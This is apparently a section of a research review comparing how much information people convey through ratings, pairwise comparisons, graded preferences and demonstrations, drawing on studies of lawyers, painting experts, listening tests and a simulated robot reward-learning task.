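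Psychologists measured the limits of rating one thing at a time long before crowdsourcing. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), George Miller reviewed experiments in which people heard a tone and had to say which of a known set it was. They almost never made mistakes with two or three tones. As experimenters added tones, the information in an answer levelled off at about 2.5 bits for pitch and 2.3 for loudness. Someone who could identify six equally likely tones without error would convey 2.6 bits. Yet most people can hear a 1% difference in frequency between two tones played one after the other.

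Spreading the tones over a much wider range of pitch barely raised the ceiling. In the models of the earlier sections, wider gaps always add information because the noise stays the same. Here the noise seems to grow with the range. To explain this, Stewart, Brown and Chater proposed in 2005 that people have no lasting internal scale for such judgements and place each item by comparing it with the one before. If they are right, a rating is a comparison with a remembered item, and any mistake the person made about that item carries over into the rating.

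Miller found that people could convey more total information about stimuli that varied in several ways at once. Chatbot responses vary this way too, so 2.5 bits isn't a strict limit for them, but preference ratings fall far below it in practice. Kluver and colleagues found that two ratings of the same item shared about 0.8 bits of information on both six-point and ten-point scales. A rater who could reliably distinguish even three levels would exceed that, so a shortage of points on the scale can't be what limits these ratings.

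*An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that listeners struggle to separate synthetic voices on a five-point scale as quality approaches that of human recordings, because two systems can have different flaws but sound equally good overall. The challenge's organisers added preference tests, which need many more answers. Comparing every pair of 27 entries takes 351 pairings. On data from the 2023 challenge, a method that chose pairs adaptively reduced this to 83, about three times the number of entries, without losing accuracy.

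Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, also recommend comparisons for listening tests because they have lower measurement error and tire people less. They cite a later paper by Shah and colleagues for the lower error, and their own experiments use simulated listeners, so their argument is not independent evidence that people judge sounds more reliably in pairs.

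### Lawyers and painting experts

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had 51 lawyers evaluate legal documents written by a language model. For each of 30 tasks, they prompted the model to write one document at each of three quality levels. A lawyer either compared the three documents in pairs or scored each with a rubric, an expert-written list of criteria that add or subtract points. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 scores.

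| Format | Favoured the intended better document | Bits about which was intended to be better | Median time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 66.9% | 0.084 | 1.92 minutes |
| Rubric score | 54.2% | 0.005 | 4.73 minutes |

Three scores rank three pairs, as do three comparisons, so the bits per answer equal the bits per pair. At the median times, comparisons provided about 2.6 bits an hour and rubric scores less than 0.1. The rubric figure is imprecise because 54.2% is close to chance, but even a rate of 60% would give only about 0.4 bits an hour.

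A rubric total also differs from a single rating. The lawyer had to check a list of criteria that someone else chose. Two documents of different quality earned the same points on a given criterion about three quarters of the time. An overall score from 1 to 10 would have taken less time and might have picked up qualities that the rubric missed.

Length explains much of the comparisons' success. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the worse document in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' original preference above chance was associated with length. If that share applied to every comparison, removing it would leave the lawyers preferring the intended better document about 56% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54%. Some of the rubrics' small margin may also depend on length. However, a longer legal analysis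 may be better because it covers more cases.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that comparisons of Chinese paintings were more consistent than ratings, but ratings took much less work. Fifteen experts judged 150 paintings on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. The paintings were divided into three categories of 50, with five experts assigned to each. The experts first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on each aspect. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs from the same category, with ties allowed.

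When the researchers converted the ratings into verdicts on the same pairs, the experts agreed less than they did in direct comparisons. The chance-corrected agreement, κ, was 0.306 for ratings and 0.373 for comparisons. All five experts gave the same verdict on 28.7% of pairs using ratings and 42.4% using comparisons. Part of this difference probably arises because the rating scale was coarse, so for many pairs one expert gave both paintings the same rating and another did not. The experts also already knew the paintings when they compared them.

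The experts used the scale differently, even though all of them could consult reference paintings for each score. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Subtracting each expert's average would correct for the difference in averages, but not for the difference in how often they gave extreme scores.

The comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7. Experts took an average of 42 seconds to compare a pair on all five aspects and 34 seconds to rate a painting, so most of the extra time came from the number of pairs. The next table shows how closely a smaller group of experts reproduced the ranking that all five experts produced with the same format.

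| Experts and format | Expert-hours per category | Correlation with the full panel's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, ratings | 0.5 | 0.791 |
| Three experts, ratings | 1.4 | 0.910 |
| One expert, comparisons | 7.2 | 0.860 |
| Three experts, comparisons | 21.6 | 0.947 |

Ratings from three experts gave a more stable ranking than one expert's comparisons and took a fifth of the time. However, the experts probably made more comparisons than a ranking requires. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the experts' judgements with a vision model's, the ranking stabilised well before 612 pairs. These correlations measure how stable a ranking is, not how accurate it is.

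Comparisons save less time when the main work is reading. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted an image, and spent much of that time reading the caption. Comparisons were not significantly faster, though participants found them more natural and less ambiguous. The time saved seems to depend on how long people take to choose a score after understanding the item, which was minutes for lawyers with a long rubric but only a few seconds for the caption raters.

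### What a grade adds

Developers of language models already collect graded comparisons. For *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, annotators scored two responses from 1 to 5 and then said whether one was much better, slightly better or tied with the other. Including preference strength in the win rates didn't change the ranking of models, but the developers report that the finer scale made annotators more confident. An evaluation averages over 800 prompts, so the direction of each preference can be enough to rank models unless one wins rarely but by a lot.

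The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allow a rough estimate of how much the grade adds to the information about which response a person prefers. If pairs with the same grade are equally hard, an answer carries 0.28 bits of this information when the observer sees the grade and 0.26 bits when they don't. This 7% gain is small, as theory predicts, but it could also be due to chance because there were only 75 repeated comparisons.

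Evidence that people are more consistent with finer scales is thin. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), annotators labelled some examples again after a week. Those who used a five-point scale agreed with themselves 76% of the time, about three percentage points more than those who only chose between two responses. If agreement means choosing the same one of five grades, each answer carried much more information than a two-way choice with similar agreement. But only five people used each format, and the standard deviation for the five-point scale was 11 percentage points.

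Whitfill and Slocum provide the most direct evidence that richer answers can improve a trained model. They found that evaluators preferred models trained on cardinal feedback, which states how much better one response is than another, and that these models scored higher on preference-based benchmarks. Training involves trading some improvements against others, so the size of a preference matters more in training than in ranking finished models. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that researchers could collect this feedback more accurately by asking people what they would pay from a fixed budget or which lotteries they would choose.

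Zhao and colleagues found that comparisons produced better training labels than direct scores did, although the labels came from a vision model. A model trained on scores derived from the vision model's pairwise judgements reached a rank correlation of 0.709 with the experts' combined scores, compared with 0.557 for one trained on the vision model's direct scores. The experts' combined scores also relied on comparisons to set the order, which may have favoured the model trained on comparisons.

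A stronger test would measure the noise and training value of both ratings and comparisons for the same responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has much of the data this would need, with 25 human ratings per response and strong or weak preferences between pairs. The spread of the ratings varied a lot between responses, but without repeated answers from the same people, we can't tell how much of that spread is noise.

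### Demonstrations and the size of the choice

Someone who demonstrates a task chooses from every behaviour they could have shown, so a demonstration could carry far more information than a comparison or a rating. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured cells, each colour with its own reward. They gave each person the same β for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which the person decides where to halt a planned path. They calculated how much information the robot could get from the best question it could ask for each type of feedback.

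Demonstrations carried the most information when β was high, but comparisons carried more when β was low. This result doesn't depend on comparisons being easier, since β was the same for both. A noisy person who has more options has more ways to make an uninformative choice, as with a choice among sixteen summaries. The robot can avoid this by offering only two options that are worth comparing.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the reversal with a toy model. Suppose a person cares about one of two aspects of a robot's behaviour, such as its speed or its noise, and wants either more or less of it. These four possibilities are equally likely, so the robot has 2 bits to learn. Each possibility has one extreme option, worth 3 to a person who wants it and −3 to a person who wants the opposite, and ten cautious options, worth 2 and −2 to the same two people. Options that concern the aspect the person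 doesn't care about are worth 1. A demonstration is a Boltzmann-rational choice among all 44 options, and a comparison is a choice between two that the robot picks.

| β | Chance of demonstrating the best option | Demonstration (bits) | Best comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.30 | 0.93 |

At β = 0.5, the person usually demonstrates a cautious option or one that concerns the wrong aspect, and the robot learns little from it. A comparison between the two extremes of one aspect, such as very fast and very slow, removes the cautious options, but it carries no information if the person cares only about another aspect, such as noise. When β is high, the demonstration reveals which aspect matters and in which direction, while a comparison cannot carry more than one bit.

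The number of aspects therefore matters as much as β. With one aspect, comparisons are better at every β, because the robot always asks about the right aspect. With many, it will usually ask about the wrong one, which favours demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues analysed only comparisons between opposite extremes of the same aspect. In this example, the robot does better at β = 1 and above by comparing an extreme of one aspect with an extreme of the other. Allowing such questions raises the β above which demonstrations are better from less than 1 to about 1.2.

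β probably differs between types of feedback, and a robot that chooses its own questions needs to know each value. In one simulation, the robot assumed a β of 10 for all three types when every true value was 1 or less. Interpreting the answers with the right β mattered more there than choosing the right questions.

The user study had seven participants, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Fitting β to each type of feedback helped when the robot could choose between the two types (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they may be less independent than the p-value implies.

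The study can't show which type of feedback is more informative in general, because the researchers deliberately made demonstrations harder. Participants gave demonstrations by steering with the arrow keys while the grid advanced six steps a second, so a full demonstration of 25 steps lasted about four seconds. If they missed a step, the agent kept sliding. For comparisons, they had unlimited time and saw how many steps each path spent on each colour. People who could plan each move might give demonstrations with a much higher β, but each one would take longer.
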